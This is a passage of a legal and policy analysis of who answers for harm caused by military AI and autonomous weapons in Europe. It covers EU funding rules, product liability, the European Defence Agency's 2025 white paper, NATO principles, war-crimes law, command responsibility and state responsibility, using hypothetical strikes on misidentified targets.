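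A bigger change is due in 2028, when the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on establishing the European Competitiveness Fund* (2025) would repeal the Defence Fund regulation and merge 14 civilian and military programmes into one fund. The proposed articles, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)555* (2025), bar activities prohibited by EU law, international law or the national law of every member state. Neither the general eligibility rules nor those for defence mention autonomous weapons. No treaty specifically bans these weapons, so the special condition would disappear unless officials restored it in the annual work programmes.

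National governments restored a condition, but with a different test. A text that the Council of the European Union (2026) prepared in June would deny money to lethal autonomous systems that operate outside "a responsible chain of human command and ..." or that armed forces could not use lawfully under IHL. The quoted phrase comes from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026) records that ministers agreed on their negotiating position on 16 June.

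The new wording is broader in some respects. It covers all actions "related to" such systems, including production and joint purchasing, while the present rule covers only development. It also applies beyond strikes against humans and removes the exception for defensive systems.

The test in the Council's text is much weaker. Under the present rule, the Commission has to consider whether a person could control the selection of a target. Under the Council's text, a commander could release a swarm of drones over a town and leave every choice of target to the software. The commander could still be part of a responsible chain of command, because someone would be answerable for the release even if nobody controlled whom the drones killed.

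The new test is also hard to apply to a product, because a chain of command belongs to the army that uses a weapon, not to the weapon. Every regular European army has a chain of command, so an applicant could pass by pointing to its future customer. The second part of the test excludes only systems that cannot be used lawfully at all, and there are probably few of these.

Screening could become lighter too. In exceptional cases, the Council's text would let the Commission award money based on the applicants' own declaration that they are eligible. The Commission would have three months after signature to complete the checks, and could not make any advance payment until they were complete.

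Parliament's industry committee adopted its position by 61 votes to 13, with 12 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back €30b budget increase*, 2026). The wording is not final, because Parliament and the Council must still agree on a common text. MEPs who want to keep "meaningful human control" therefore have a vote on a binding law, which they did not have in 2021.

A smaller programme, AGILE, may start sooner. Parliament approved the €115 million scheme for small companies with new defence technologies in October 2026, by 536 votes to 101 (The Brussels Times, *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield*, 2026). The Council had yet to give its final approval. The law firm Vinge's summary of the funding rules lists an exclusion for products that international law prohibits, but none for autonomous weapons.

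### Suing the supplier

A supplier could face civil liability even where the AI Act does not apply. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and has no exemption for military goods. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts may presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is otherwise likely to be right.

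If a recognition system mistakes a bus for a military lorry and passengers are killed, their relatives could argue that the software was defective. The supplier would reply that an operator confirmed the target. That alone would not remove its liability, because under the directive a company's liability is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the damage.

The relatives would still face serious obstacles. If the strike took place outside the EU, a European court might have to apply the law of the country where it happened instead of the directive. A supplier that had sold the software only to a non-EU army could argue that it had never put the product on the EU market. The defence ministry might refuse to release the logs. The directive is also too new for any court to have decided what level of safety a civilian is entitled to expect from targeting software, particularly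 if the army knew and accepted its error rate.

Claims within Europe are easier to imagine, such as one by a soldier injured by a faulty drone during training. National law still governs claims based on a company's negligence, since the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025.

A successful claimant would receive compensation, usually from a company, without the engineer or officer who made the mistake being identified. Whether a developer can be guilty of a crime is a separate question. Most suppliers probably face a greater financial risk from their contract with the ministry, which can set a maximum error rate and require access to logs and repayment if the system falls short.

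## The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI

A ministry that wants to write responsibility into its contracts needs a list of the parties involved. The most detailed list from an EU body is in the European Defence Agency (EDA) white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, dated 9 May 2025. The EDA helps defence ministries plan, research and buy equipment together, but it commands no troops. A working group of volunteers from industry, universities and some ministries wrote the paper as "food for thought". Its annexes include nine use cases and a longer story about an armed drone.

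### A designated responsible party

The main passage on responsibility is a single bullet point in section 3.2.3, where the working group applies the EU's founding values to defence. On the rule of law, the group wants every military AI system to be "unequivocally linked to a designated responsible party", which may be an individual, an organisation or a government body. That party bears full legal and ethical accountability for the system's actions, decisions and consequences.

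In 2021 Parliament had asked for an identifiable human being. A ministry can meet the EDA's version of this requirement by designating itself. That may help victims seeking compensation, but it does not identify anyone a court martial could try.

The EDA's version also attaches responsibility to a system, whereas Parliament attached it to a decision. An army may use one targeting program for thousands of strikes under dozens of commanders. The designated party would be the same for every strike, so knowing its name would not help an inquiry find out who approved a particular strike on a school.

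The word "full" is too strong. Designating a colonel neither makes the colonel guilty of a strike that someone else ordered nor protects the person who ordered it. The passage makes more sense as a duty to provide a single point of contact for complaints, records and compensation.

Chapter 6, on how people work with AI, is stricter. The group wants clear accountability at every stage of an operation, down to the team and the individual, and oversight by natural persons. This is closer to Parliament's position and improves on it in one way, by allowing for decisions that several people share. Six sub-groups drafted the paper in parallel, which may be why the two passages don't match.

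### Roles and levels

The working group took most of its roles from ISO/IEC 22989, a civilian standard on AI terms, and added some for defence. A *producer* designs, develops and tests a system, and a *provider* supplies it. *Partners* include the integrator, who builds the AI into a larger system, and the auditor, who checks whether organisations follow standards, policies and the law. The *relevant authorities* are legislators, courts, the executive (including the military) and bodies such as NATO and the EDA.

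The armed forces are the *customer*, which has three roles within it:

- The *operator* is an individual or entity that oversees the system and intervenes when necessary. The operator also monitors ethical concerns, manages security risks and ensures compliance with regulations, which is a lot to ask of a corporal with a tablet.
- The *technical responsible* is an organisation or entity in charge of integration and performance.
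- The *legal responsible* is an organisation or entity accountable for compliance with the law. The definition mentions data privacy, intellectual property, contracts, fairness and transparency. IHL comes in only through the general phrase about applicable legal frameworks.

The last of these resembles the duties of a corporate compliance department. It also fits the paper's glossary, which defines accountability as being answerable for actions and responsibility as an obligation to act. A "responsible" organisation is therefore obliged to act, but the group never says whether it is also the designated responsible party of section 3.2.3.

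The commander has no separate role in the white paper. In some use cases the commander is a kind of operator, and in others the chain of command appears among the authorities. Neither category covers a commander's main decisions, which are whether and where to use the system, and at what risk to civilians.

Roles are supposed to vary with the level of activity. The strategic level covers long-term planning, the operational level turns plans into projects and allocates resources, and the tactical level covers daily work, including on the battlefield. Users of the scheme combine a level with a use case to identify the people involved. This is sensible because the official who chose a system and the soldier who switched it on should answer for different things. But the group copied much the same list from one level to the next, and it included "pilots in the surroundings" among the operators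 of a system for labelling classified documents.

### Transferring risk from supplier to user

According to the working group, military AI usually requires "a formal transfer of risk and ownership from the supplier to the user", because only the state may decide to use force. The state therefore takes over the risk from the company that built the weapon.

The white paper proposes a buying process in which the buyer and the supplier list the risks before the critical design review, the last major check on a design. For each risk, they agree on a countermeasure and a way to measure its effect. They test the countermeasures before acceptance, and the military then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. These records would show an investigator what error rate the military knew about when it took delivery. However, the paper leaves acceptance to "stakeholders" and does not require a named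 officer to sign.

The argument from the state's prerogative applies much better to the decision to use force than to defects. If a company mislabels its training images and the software therefore mistakes buses for lorries, the state's monopoly on force is no reason to excuse the company. An agreement between a ministry and its supplier also doesn't bind injured people, who never signed it.

Updates complicate the transfer further. The group expects armies to change some models overnight for the next day's mission, which leaves little time to repeat the tests. It also expects checking to shift from development to monitoring in use, because engineers cannot test AI systems exhaustively in advance. Both changes move some responsibility from the supplier to the army.

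### A failure in air defence

An annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) describes one tactical use case in which a network of radars, cameras and microphones watches a country's airspace. Software controls the sensors, tracks aircraft and classifies them "within a pre-defined probability range". It also instructs weapon stations to neutralise hostile drones. If some sensors fail, operators have to piece together the air picture from other sources, which increases their workload and slows decisions. *TAID* warns that this may cost lives.

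In a hypothetical case, jamming cuts off two radars. The software keeps using the remaining sensors and classifies a light aircraft carrying a family as a hostile drone. A captain with less than a minute to decide accepts the classification, and a missile destroys the aircraft. The table shows who fills every main role, including those that the annex leaves out of this case.

| Role | In the annex's list? | Who might fill it | What an inquiry could ask |
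|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | No | Company that trained the classifier | Did it test with sensors missing? |
| Provider | No | Main contractor | Did it disclose the error rate? |
| Integrator | No | Company that connected the radars | Why did no warning appear? |
| Data provider | No | Air force archive | Did the data include light aircraft? |
| Evaluator and auditor | No | Test centre, outside inspectors | Did they find the weakness? |
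| Trainer | Yes | Air-defence school | Had the crew practised with radars down? |
| Technical responsible | Yes | Air force engineering branch | Why was the system still running? |
| Legal responsible | Yes | Ministry department | Did it check the system against IHL? |
| Operator | Yes | Sergeant at the console | Did the sergeant see that radars were missing? |
| Commander | Yes, as an operator | The captain | Why accept the classification? |
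| Authorities | No | Chain of command, military court | Who failed in their duty? |
| Subjects | Yes | The family, as "neutral" | None |

If all the roles were filled, investigators would have a good list of people to contact. The annex's list is much shorter and omits the companies that built the system.

Even the complete list gives no role responsibility for some important decisions, such as setting the probability at which the software classifies an aircraft as hostile, or allowing the software to keep directing weapons after it had lost two radars. The use case also has no step at which a person approves each shot. In NATO's procedure, whoever holds target engagement authority would do this, but here the captain and the sergeant are both operators, so the scheme does not distinguish the person who gave the order from the one who watched the screen.

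Another use case, a drone that attacks by itself, has a more serious flaw. The group assigns legal responsibility to "procurement agencies", lists no commander and leaves the entry for authorities blank. A procurement agency can answer for buying a poor drone, but it does not decide where the drone flies.

The white paper's examples of risk include a new autonomous system that makes people's responsibilities "opaque" because nobody reassessed their roles, and software that unintentionally bypasses the command hierarchy. However, the paper does not apply these warnings to its own lists.

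### What the operator must be able to do

Chapters 6 and 7 are more convincing because they deal with whether an operator can do the job. Designers often use a human as the backup when the technology fails. The working group objects to treating people as the ultimate failsafe and wants designers to model the conditions the human backup would face, including fatigue, boredom and a lost connection.

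The interface must show clearly who is in control at each moment. Explanations must arrive in time and suit the task without overloading the operator with information. Operators must understand why the software made a recommendation and be able to predict its behaviour, direct it, and intervene when necessary. They also need training often enough to keep their skills. In one of the paper's examples, a pilot who has grown used to automation can no longer handle the aircraft when the AI switches itself off in wind shear.

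These requirements make meaningful human control, which the group calls one of the most contentious subjects in the field, somewhat more specific. They would also help an inquiry assign responsibility. If the captain's screen never showed that two radars were missing, much of the blame moves from the captain to whoever designed or accepted the screen. But the paper sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum workload, and the group concedes that good measures of ethical performance are scarce. In Chapter 7, the group also accepts that some urgent operations may have no human in the loop, provided they have strict guidelines and fail-safe mechanisms.

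Chapter 7 requires one named person, a "Value Lead" trained in both ethics and engineering, to oversee each system's whole design life cycle. The certification belongs to the individual, and the certifying body can withdraw it for misconduct. The group therefore assigned the ethics of design to a named person, although an organisation may answer for what the finished system does in war.

### A drone that cannot be called back

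The human-factors annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) uses an example to show how little an operator may control. An experienced drone pilot is defending a position against armoured personnel carriers. Her new drone can finish an attack by itself if jamming cuts the signal, but it cannot tell friend from foe because both sides use similar vehicles. She keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops.

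When the enemy vehicles come into view, the video is poor and dust clouds may confuse the software. One of her colleagues attacks manually and loses the connection during the final approach. She switches on her drone's autonomous mode, confirms the vehicle she wants to hit, and loses her own video when the drone is still several hundred metres away from it. A teammate watching through another drone tells her that the vehicle has stopped moving.

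The operator made an informed decision about a particular target, so there would be an identifiable human, as Parliament requires. But after the signal was lost, she could neither see nor stop the attack. The working group concludes that commanders have to exercise control "before the loop", by settling rules of engagement and instructions for recovery in advance. An operator needs to know, for instance, whether a drone that loses its target will search for another one. The people who wrote those rules therefore share responsibility for the attack, although the role scheme does not give them a separate role.

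The annex also considers what should happen if such a drone hits friendly troops. The group favours holding the defence force collectively responsible over blaming the operator, whom it describes as a possible "second victim". It recommends a "just culture", a practice best known from aviation, in which staff can report honest mistakes, but not malpractice, without fear of punishment.

This is fair to the pilot and probably good for safety, since people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. It is less satisfactory for the families of the dead, unless someone higher up explains why the army deployed a drone that could not recognise its own side. The group does not say who should give that explanation, and it admits that regulation has not yet settled who has authority and who is responsible at different levels of autonomy.

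### Who wrote it, and whom it binds

The paper does not bind member states. Its introduction says that the recommendations create no commitment or obligation and should partly feed into a second version of the EDA's action plan on AI. The paper also says that its human-factors requirements came from discussion among experts, without a formal process for defining them.

National defence ministries approved the European Defence Agency's *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence* (2025). Delft University of Technology's catalogue entry dates the approval to 9 December 2024, but the paper's version history gives that as the submission date. Approving a discussion paper commits a ministry to little, and none of the ministries promised to designate anyone.

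Ten of the 16 listed authors worked for companies, seven of them at Airbus, Indra, MBDA or Thales. Three came from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, two from universities and one from the EDA. Airbus staff had already worked on the subject in *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, an initial assessment by Azzano, Boria and colleagues for a combat aircraft project of France, Germany and Spain. Two of the engineers who wrote it later joined the EDA's group.

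This mix of authors may explain why the paper follows a product from design to delivery in such detail but has so little on command. The statement that risk passes to the user also benefits suppliers, although it probably just describes normal practice in defence contracts. The authors were not lenient everywhere, since the requirements for interfaces, testing and training would cost their employers money.

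### NATO's principle

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for military AI in 2021 and reaffirmed them in 2024: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principle of responsibility and accountability calls for "clear human responsibility". Holding only an organisation responsible would not satisfy it, so NATO's position on this point is closer to Parliament's than to the EDA's.

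The white paper's glossary repeats NATO's definition of governability almost word for word, including the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, but its definition of responsibility does not mention human beings.

The wording of NATO's principles is also vague, since it does not specify which human is responsible or require anyone to record a name. The principles are a baseline for allies and do not override national or international obligations. A Data and AI Review Board turns them into practical toolkits.

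ICDS finds that the United States, driven by competition with China, has "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy. This has weakened political support for addressing them. A European ministry that buys American software and wants a person to answer for its use will have to require this in its own rules and contracts. Under the EDA's paper, the ministry could name an organisation instead of a person.

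### Follow-up in 2025 and 2026

The European Defence Agency's *Latest publications* list shows the white paper in May 2025 but still no second version of the action plan by January 2026. In November 2025 the agency brought governments, NATO, Ukraine and industry together in Tallinn to discuss autonomous systems. According to the agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the forum stressed trustworthy AI in line with the action plan, particularly good datasets, standard training methods and robust testing. These are the engineering parts of the white paper, and the report's account of the forum does not mention who is responsible for a system.

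Practical work moved faster, and during 2025 the agency tested AI decision support for air and missile defence, a use close to the imagined case of the captain and the light aircraft. It also planned a study of generative AI for defence. Trials of autonomous logistics vehicles near Rome produced a guide for ministries buying such vehicles. A clause requiring a named responsible officer would fit well in such a guide, because buyers could copy it into their contracts.

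In May 2026 defence ministers agreed to strengthen the European Defence Agency (EDA) in steps over three years. The proposal has five lines of action, including a dedicated structure for joint procurement (European Defence Agency, 2026). In November the ministers endorsed eight areas for cooperation, including cruise missiles and a secure defence cloud, and the agency is to receive a larger budget (Nordic Defence Sector, *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation*, 2026). If the EDA starts to buy autonomous weapons for several countries, its own use case would make it, as the procurement agency, the "legal responsible" for drones that national troops launch and that it has no power to recall.

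## How the law holds operators, commanders and states responsible

Liability for a drone's attacks comes from criminal law, which deals with individuals who commit war crimes, and from the law of state responsibility, which deals with states that breach their international obligations. Both can apply to the same strike, according to *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. A procurement agency does not become liable just because a white paper lists it as the "legal responsible".

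Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a state is responsible for breaching any rule of international humanitarian law (IHL), while an individual commits a war crime only if the violation is serious and international or national law makes it criminal. A commander can therefore violate IHL without committing a war crime. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law also makes this distinction in *Duty of commanders*.

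Most of the rules come from two treaties. Additional Protocol I of 1977 supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds all EU member states. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court (ICC). In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Lawyers can therefore only predict how judges would apply these treaties to AI.

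### Committing or ordering an unlawful attack

To convict someone over an unlawful attack, prosecutors generally have to prove four things. A human being must have acted in connection with an armed conflict. The act must be a serious violation of IHL, such as an attack on civilians. The accused must have had the required state of mind and taken part in the crime in a way the law recognises.

Article 25 of the Rome Statute lists the ways of taking part in a crime, including committing it, alone or with others, ordering it, and assisting it, for example by providing the means. A commander who orders a strike on a building he or she knows is a school is directly liable, so prosecutors do not need a special doctrine for commanders in that case.

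The two crimes most relevant to targeting are intentionally attacking civilians and launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Under Additional Protocol I, either crime requires that the attack killed or seriously injured someone. Under the Rome Statute, launching the attack is enough, but for the second crime the expected harm must be "clearly" excessive. When nobody can reconstruct why an autonomous weapon chose its target, the crimes may be harder to prove under the protocol because prosecutors must link the attack to the deaths or injuries.

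Autonomous weapons also make it less clear who carried out the attack. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories that treat the strike as the weapon's own act. According to Bo, Gaeta doubts that an attack caused by a system failure counts as the act of the user or commander. Decision-support systems hardly raise this problem. A false identification by such a system does harm only if a human acts on it, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*.

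A person may also fail to act when they should, as when a supervisor watches a drone turn towards a school bus and doesn't press the stop button. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) adds that committing a crime by omission seems possible only where the crime requires a result, such as a death. The supervisor might therefore be guilty in one country but not in another. Bo expects omissions to become more important as AI leaves people mainly to supervise.

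### Intent, recklessness and negligence

When a machine has made the mistake, the accused's state of mind is usually the hardest element to prove. Article 30 of the *Rome Statute* (reproduced by Public.Law) normally requires "intent and knowledge" for a crime. A person intends a consequence if he or she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". According to Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), the ICC's Appeals Chamber interpreted this awareness in 2014 as virtual certainty.

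Conscious risk-taking is the next standard below virtual certainty. Common-law countries call it recklessness, which means taking an unjustified risk that one has foreseen. Many European legal systems have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harmful result and accepts it. Negligence is a lower standard still, and means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed.

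| State of mind | A user of a tool with a known error rate | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wants to hit civilians and uses the tool as cover | Crime | Crime |
| Indirect intent | Is virtually certain that the strike will hit civilians | Crime | Crime |
| Recklessness or *dolus eventualis* | Sees a serious risk that the target is civilian and strikes anyway | Crime on the prevailing reading | Disputed, probably no crime |
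| Negligence | Misses a warning that a careful officer would have noticed | No crime | No crime, except under command responsibility |

Under the protocol, the accused must have acted "wilfully". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, interprets this to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. Bo and colleagues record that international criminal tribunals have agreed. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes Article 30 of the Rome Statute as stricter, citing the ICC's refusal in the *Katanga* case to extend liability to risk-taking. Bo and colleagues consider it less settled whether this stricter standard applies to attacks on civilians, because the wording of that crime includes its own term, "intentionally", which may not mean the same as Article 30.

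Which row of the table a user falls into, if any, depends on how likely an error was in the particular strike, whether the user realised this, and what he or she did about it. Knowing the error rate is not enough by itself. A pilot may know that one bomb in 50 misses and still have no reason to think that the next one will. Someone who knows the error rate and checks each target carefully may not even be negligent.

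There is good reason to require more than negligence for a war-crimes conviction. Soldiers decide quickly on incomplete information, and a conviction carries a heavy sentence and lasting disgrace. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the mistaken belief that it is an enemy tank should not be treated like one who massacres villagers. But this requirement means that careless killing often goes unpunished as a war crime, even when better checks would have prevented it.

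Because of automation bias, an officer may trust a tool so completely that they never consciously see a risk, and therefore cannot be reckless. In a 2021 article summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo concluded that even *dolus eventualis* would often be too demanding a test when humans and machines select targets together. This gives a careless officer a legal advantage over one who reads the tool's test report. Armies could reduce that advantage by giving every user the tool's error figures in writing and recording that they received them.

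### Command responsibility

Prosecutors often turn to command responsibility when they cannot prove that a senior officer ordered a crime. The doctrine appears in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and Article 28 of the Rome Statute. It has four elements, in addition to a crime by the forces under command:

- **A superior-subordinate relationship.** The superior may be a military commander or a civilian, and the relationship may be formal or exist only in fact.
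- **Effective control.** The superior must have the practical ability to prevent or punish the crimes. In the *Bemba* case, ICC judges looked for powers such as issuing orders, disciplining troops and withdrawing them from the fighting.
- **Actual or imputed knowledge.** Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" about the crimes. A civilian superior must have known or have consciously disregarded clear information, as the text in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* shows.
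- **Failure to prevent or punish.** The superior must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to stop the crimes, punish them or refer them to the competent authorities.

The "should have known" standard in command responsibility is close to negligence, which makes the doctrine attractive for cases involving AI. A commander who failed to ask about a tool's error rate might be liable even if they did not see the danger.

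Spadaro argues, however, that an autonomous weapon does not fit the doctrine, because command is a relationship between people and differs from control over a weapon. Commanders can switch a drone off or restrict it to an area, but they can do much the same with a missile, and that does not make the missile a subordinate. A machine also cannot form intent, so it cannot commit a crime, and a commander cannot punish it or send it for trial.

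Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) defend the opposite view in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. According to Spadaro, they argue that a commander's power over an autonomous cyber weapon resembles power over troops, and that the weapon need only carry out the prohibited act for command responsibility to apply. They compare the weapon to a soldier who kills someone but whom a court excuses because of diminished mental capacity. The commander who failed to prevent the killing may still be liable. Spadaro replies that an excuse is an exception for a particular person, whereas no machine can have a guilty mind.

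Spadaro has the better reading of current law, since the treaties refer to forces and subordinates whom a superior can punish. Command responsibility therefore applies only if a human subordinate has committed a crime. If the operator honestly relied on the software and committed no crime, the commander is not liable under this doctrine, however carelessly the commander supervised.

Prosecutors could instead leave the doctrine aside and charge the commander directly for deploying the system. This works if the commander knew that a weapon could not distinguish soldiers from civilians and still released it over a crowded town. It works less well for an ordinary malfunction, because the prosecution must prove the commander's own intent or, where the law allows it, recklessness. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof similarly concludes in *War Torts* that nobody is directly liable if nobody intended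 the violation or acted recklessly.

Spadaro accepts that a first malfunction may involve no crime, but it puts the commander and the operator on notice that the system is faulty. If the operator then keeps using the system with the state of mind the crime requires, the commander can be liable for not stopping the operator. To avoid liability, the commander may have to withdraw the system until engineers have corrected it.

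Legislators could extend the doctrine of command responsibility to machines, but Spadaro considers this neither necessary nor useful, because it would punish commanders for things they could not foresee. Under their existing duty to prevent crimes, commanders should ensure that operators are trained in how a system works and fails, limit where and when it operates, and demand reports on its attacks.

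### Precautions and weapons review

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to refrain from an attack that would cause excessive harm. The same article requires the crew to call off an attack on the wrong target. Another article requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian, but it doesn't define how much doubt is needed.

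These rules fit a tool with a known error rate better than criminal law does. If a second look at drone footage would take five minutes and catch most errors, an army will struggle to argue that the check was not feasible. In a sudden firefight, there may be no time for it. Spadaro also argues that the duty of constant care for civilians requires soldiers and commanders to understand how their weapons work.

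Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime under international law. But it can make the state responsible, and prosecutors can use it as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians. An officer who repeatedly declines to look at available footage will find it harder to claim an honest mistake.

Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers software that only recommends targets. Ministries would do well to review such software anyway, since a wrong recommendation can lead to as many deaths as an error in a missile's guidance.

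Reviewers have no agreed error rate for deciding whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Bo asks whether being wrong half the time is enough, or whether the weapon must be wrong 70 per cent of the time, and finds no consensus among states. Measured accuracy also depends on the test data, so a tool that performs well in a desert may fail in a city.

The review can still help to establish liability later. It may lead to restrictions in the weapon's manual, such as a ban on using the system in towns, and an officer who breaks them can hardly claim ignorance. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) places these reviews in the procurement phase, when officials also specify how people and the system will interact. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* warns that procurement promotes responsible use only if states deliberately structure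 it that way.

### Negligence in German and Dutch law

National criminal law can go further than the international treaties. It also usually matters more in practice, because the ICC acts only when states are unwilling or unable to prosecute genuinely. National laws vary widely. Among the ICC's then 123 member states, Case Matrix Network counted at least 16 whose laws included all or many of the Rome Statute's requirements for military command responsibility, and at least 50 others with various provisions for punishing commanders.

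Under Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law, a commander who negligently fails to supervise a subordinate faces up to three years in prison, but only if the subordinate commits an international crime that the commander could have foreseen and prevented.

The country's Military Penal Code punishes superiors who fail to supervise subordinates properly and thereby cause, at least negligently, a serious consequence such as a danger to someone's life. The maximum sentence is three years for a deliberate failure and six months for a grossly negligent one. This offence could apply to an officer who let analysts approve an AI tool's targets unchecked, even if the analysts were innocent. A careless order that kills someone may also be negligent homicide under ordinary criminal law, unless the attack was lawful under IHL.

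In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The bombs killed dozens of people, including civilians. The federal prosecutor closed the case in 2010, having found that Klein believed only insurgents were at the scene. An informant had told the Germans that no civilians were there. To convict someone of launching a disproportionate attack, German law requires that they expected excessive civilian harm as certain. The prosecutor also considered the order lawful on the information available. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found the investigation adequate.

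If software had taken the informant's place, the legal question would still have been roughly what the colonel believed and whether there was a feasible way to check. But an officer may find it harder to question a program that gives only a score than to cross-examine an informant.

The Netherlands also punishes negligent superiors under its International Crimes Act. A superior who should reasonably have suspected a subordinate's international crime, and culpably neglects to act against it, faces up to two-thirds of the maximum sentence for that crime. The maximum is lower because carelessness is less blameworthy than intent. As in the German international crimes code, the offence requires a subordinate to have committed or intended a crime, so it does not apply when everyone made an honest mistake.

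### When a state is responsible

A state is responsible for an act or omission that breaches its international obligations and is legally attributable to it. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules on attribution in 2001. Armed forces are organs of the state, so their conduct is attributed to it even when soldiers exceed their orders. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict must also, where appropriate, pay compensation for its forces' violations.

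Holding a state responsible doesn't require proof of which soldier was guilty, which helps when many people have contributed to a strike. Bo and colleagues describe one view that IHL requires a single person, such as the commander, to make all the legal judgements behind an attack, and another that these duties belong to the whole chain of command. On either view, the state must organise that chain so that it can comply with the law, and may have to create new roles for AI.

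A private developer's conduct counts as the state's only if the developer acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. But a state still breaches its own duty if it buys a company's weapon without a proper legal review. A state may also be responsible for knowingly helping another state to violate IHL, for instance by supplying a targeting system to an ally that uses it on civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether the supplier must also intend to help with the violation.

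Attributing an act to a state is often easier than proving a breach. A commander who takes all feasible precautions may kill civilians without putting the state in breach of IHL. Victims also have few courts to turn to. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a damages claim over the Kunduz strike, partly because it held that the ordinary law on official liability did not cover armed missions abroad.

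### Attribution in EU-led operations

In an EU-led operation, victims may also have to establish whether the EU, a member state or both are responsible. In 2011 the International Law Commission adopted separate articles on the responsibility of international organisations, which are not a treaty but which courts often use. Under Article 7, the conduct of troops that a state puts at an organisation's disposal counts as the organisation's if the organisation has "effective control" over that conduct. Unlike in command responsibility, "effective control" here concerns who controlled a particular act, whether or not that party could punish anyone for it.

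Courts have applied different tests to decide whether a state or the United Nations is responsible for what troops do. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of NATO-led troops in Kosovo to the United Nations, because the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control". In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court looked more closely at who had controlled events on the ground. It held the Netherlands responsible for Dutch peacekeepers who had made Bosnian Muslim men leave their compound at Srebrenica in 1995. It also accepted that the same conduct could in principle be attributed to both a state and the United Nations.

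The Dutch approach suits EU operations better because the EU's operation commander has at most operational control, while governments keep full command, discipline and the power to impose caveats. Suppose an Italian admiral commanding an EU operation orders a Greek frigate to fire on a boat that software has identified as hostile. The EU is strongly linked to the strike because its commander ordered it. Greece is too if its officers could have refused, or if they fired under Greek rules. A court could hold both responsible, and victims could then claim compensation from either, but no more than their loss in total.

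AI adds a difficulty that the Srebrenica case did not raise. The Greek navy may have set the software's threshold for "hostile" months before the admiral saw the alert. That setting may have influenced the choice of target more than anything the admiral did on the day, but a test of control over the particular act may not cover it. The EU and the contributing states should therefore agree in advance who approves software settings and who keeps the logs.

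Contributing states may have different rules on human control. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) finds that EU members agree on the need for human oversight but differ in how much autonomy they accept. Germany favours structured limits, while France is more flexible about when people must intervene. Dutch, French and German units could follow the same EU order with different safeguards.

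It is also unclear where victims could sue the EU. The EU cannot be a party before the International Court of Justice and has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights. In a 2024 case about a civilian mission in Kosovo, the EU's Court of Justice held that it could review acts in foreign and security policy that do not directly involve political or strategic choices. It remains open whether approving a targeting tool is a strategic choice or routine management.

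### Two hundred targets and one fatal error

Suppose an army buys a decision-support tool that identifies buildings as enemy firing positions. Tests have shown that 5 per cent of its nominations are wrong, and everyone involved knows this. During an offensive the tool nominates 200 buildings, ten of them wrongly. Analysts reject eight of the ten, and the commander approves the remaining 192 buildings. The two undetected errors lead to strikes on an empty barn and a farmhouse, and the strike on the farmhouse kills a family.

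**The operator.** The analyst who cleared the farmhouse did not intend to attack civilians. The analyst believed it was a firing position, and the tool was right about that 19 times out of 20. If the analyst skipped the required check of drone footage, that was probably negligent and may lead to disciplinary action or a charge under national law. Automation bias makes such negligence more likely. If the analyst saw children in the yard and cleared the building anyway, that was reckless or worse.

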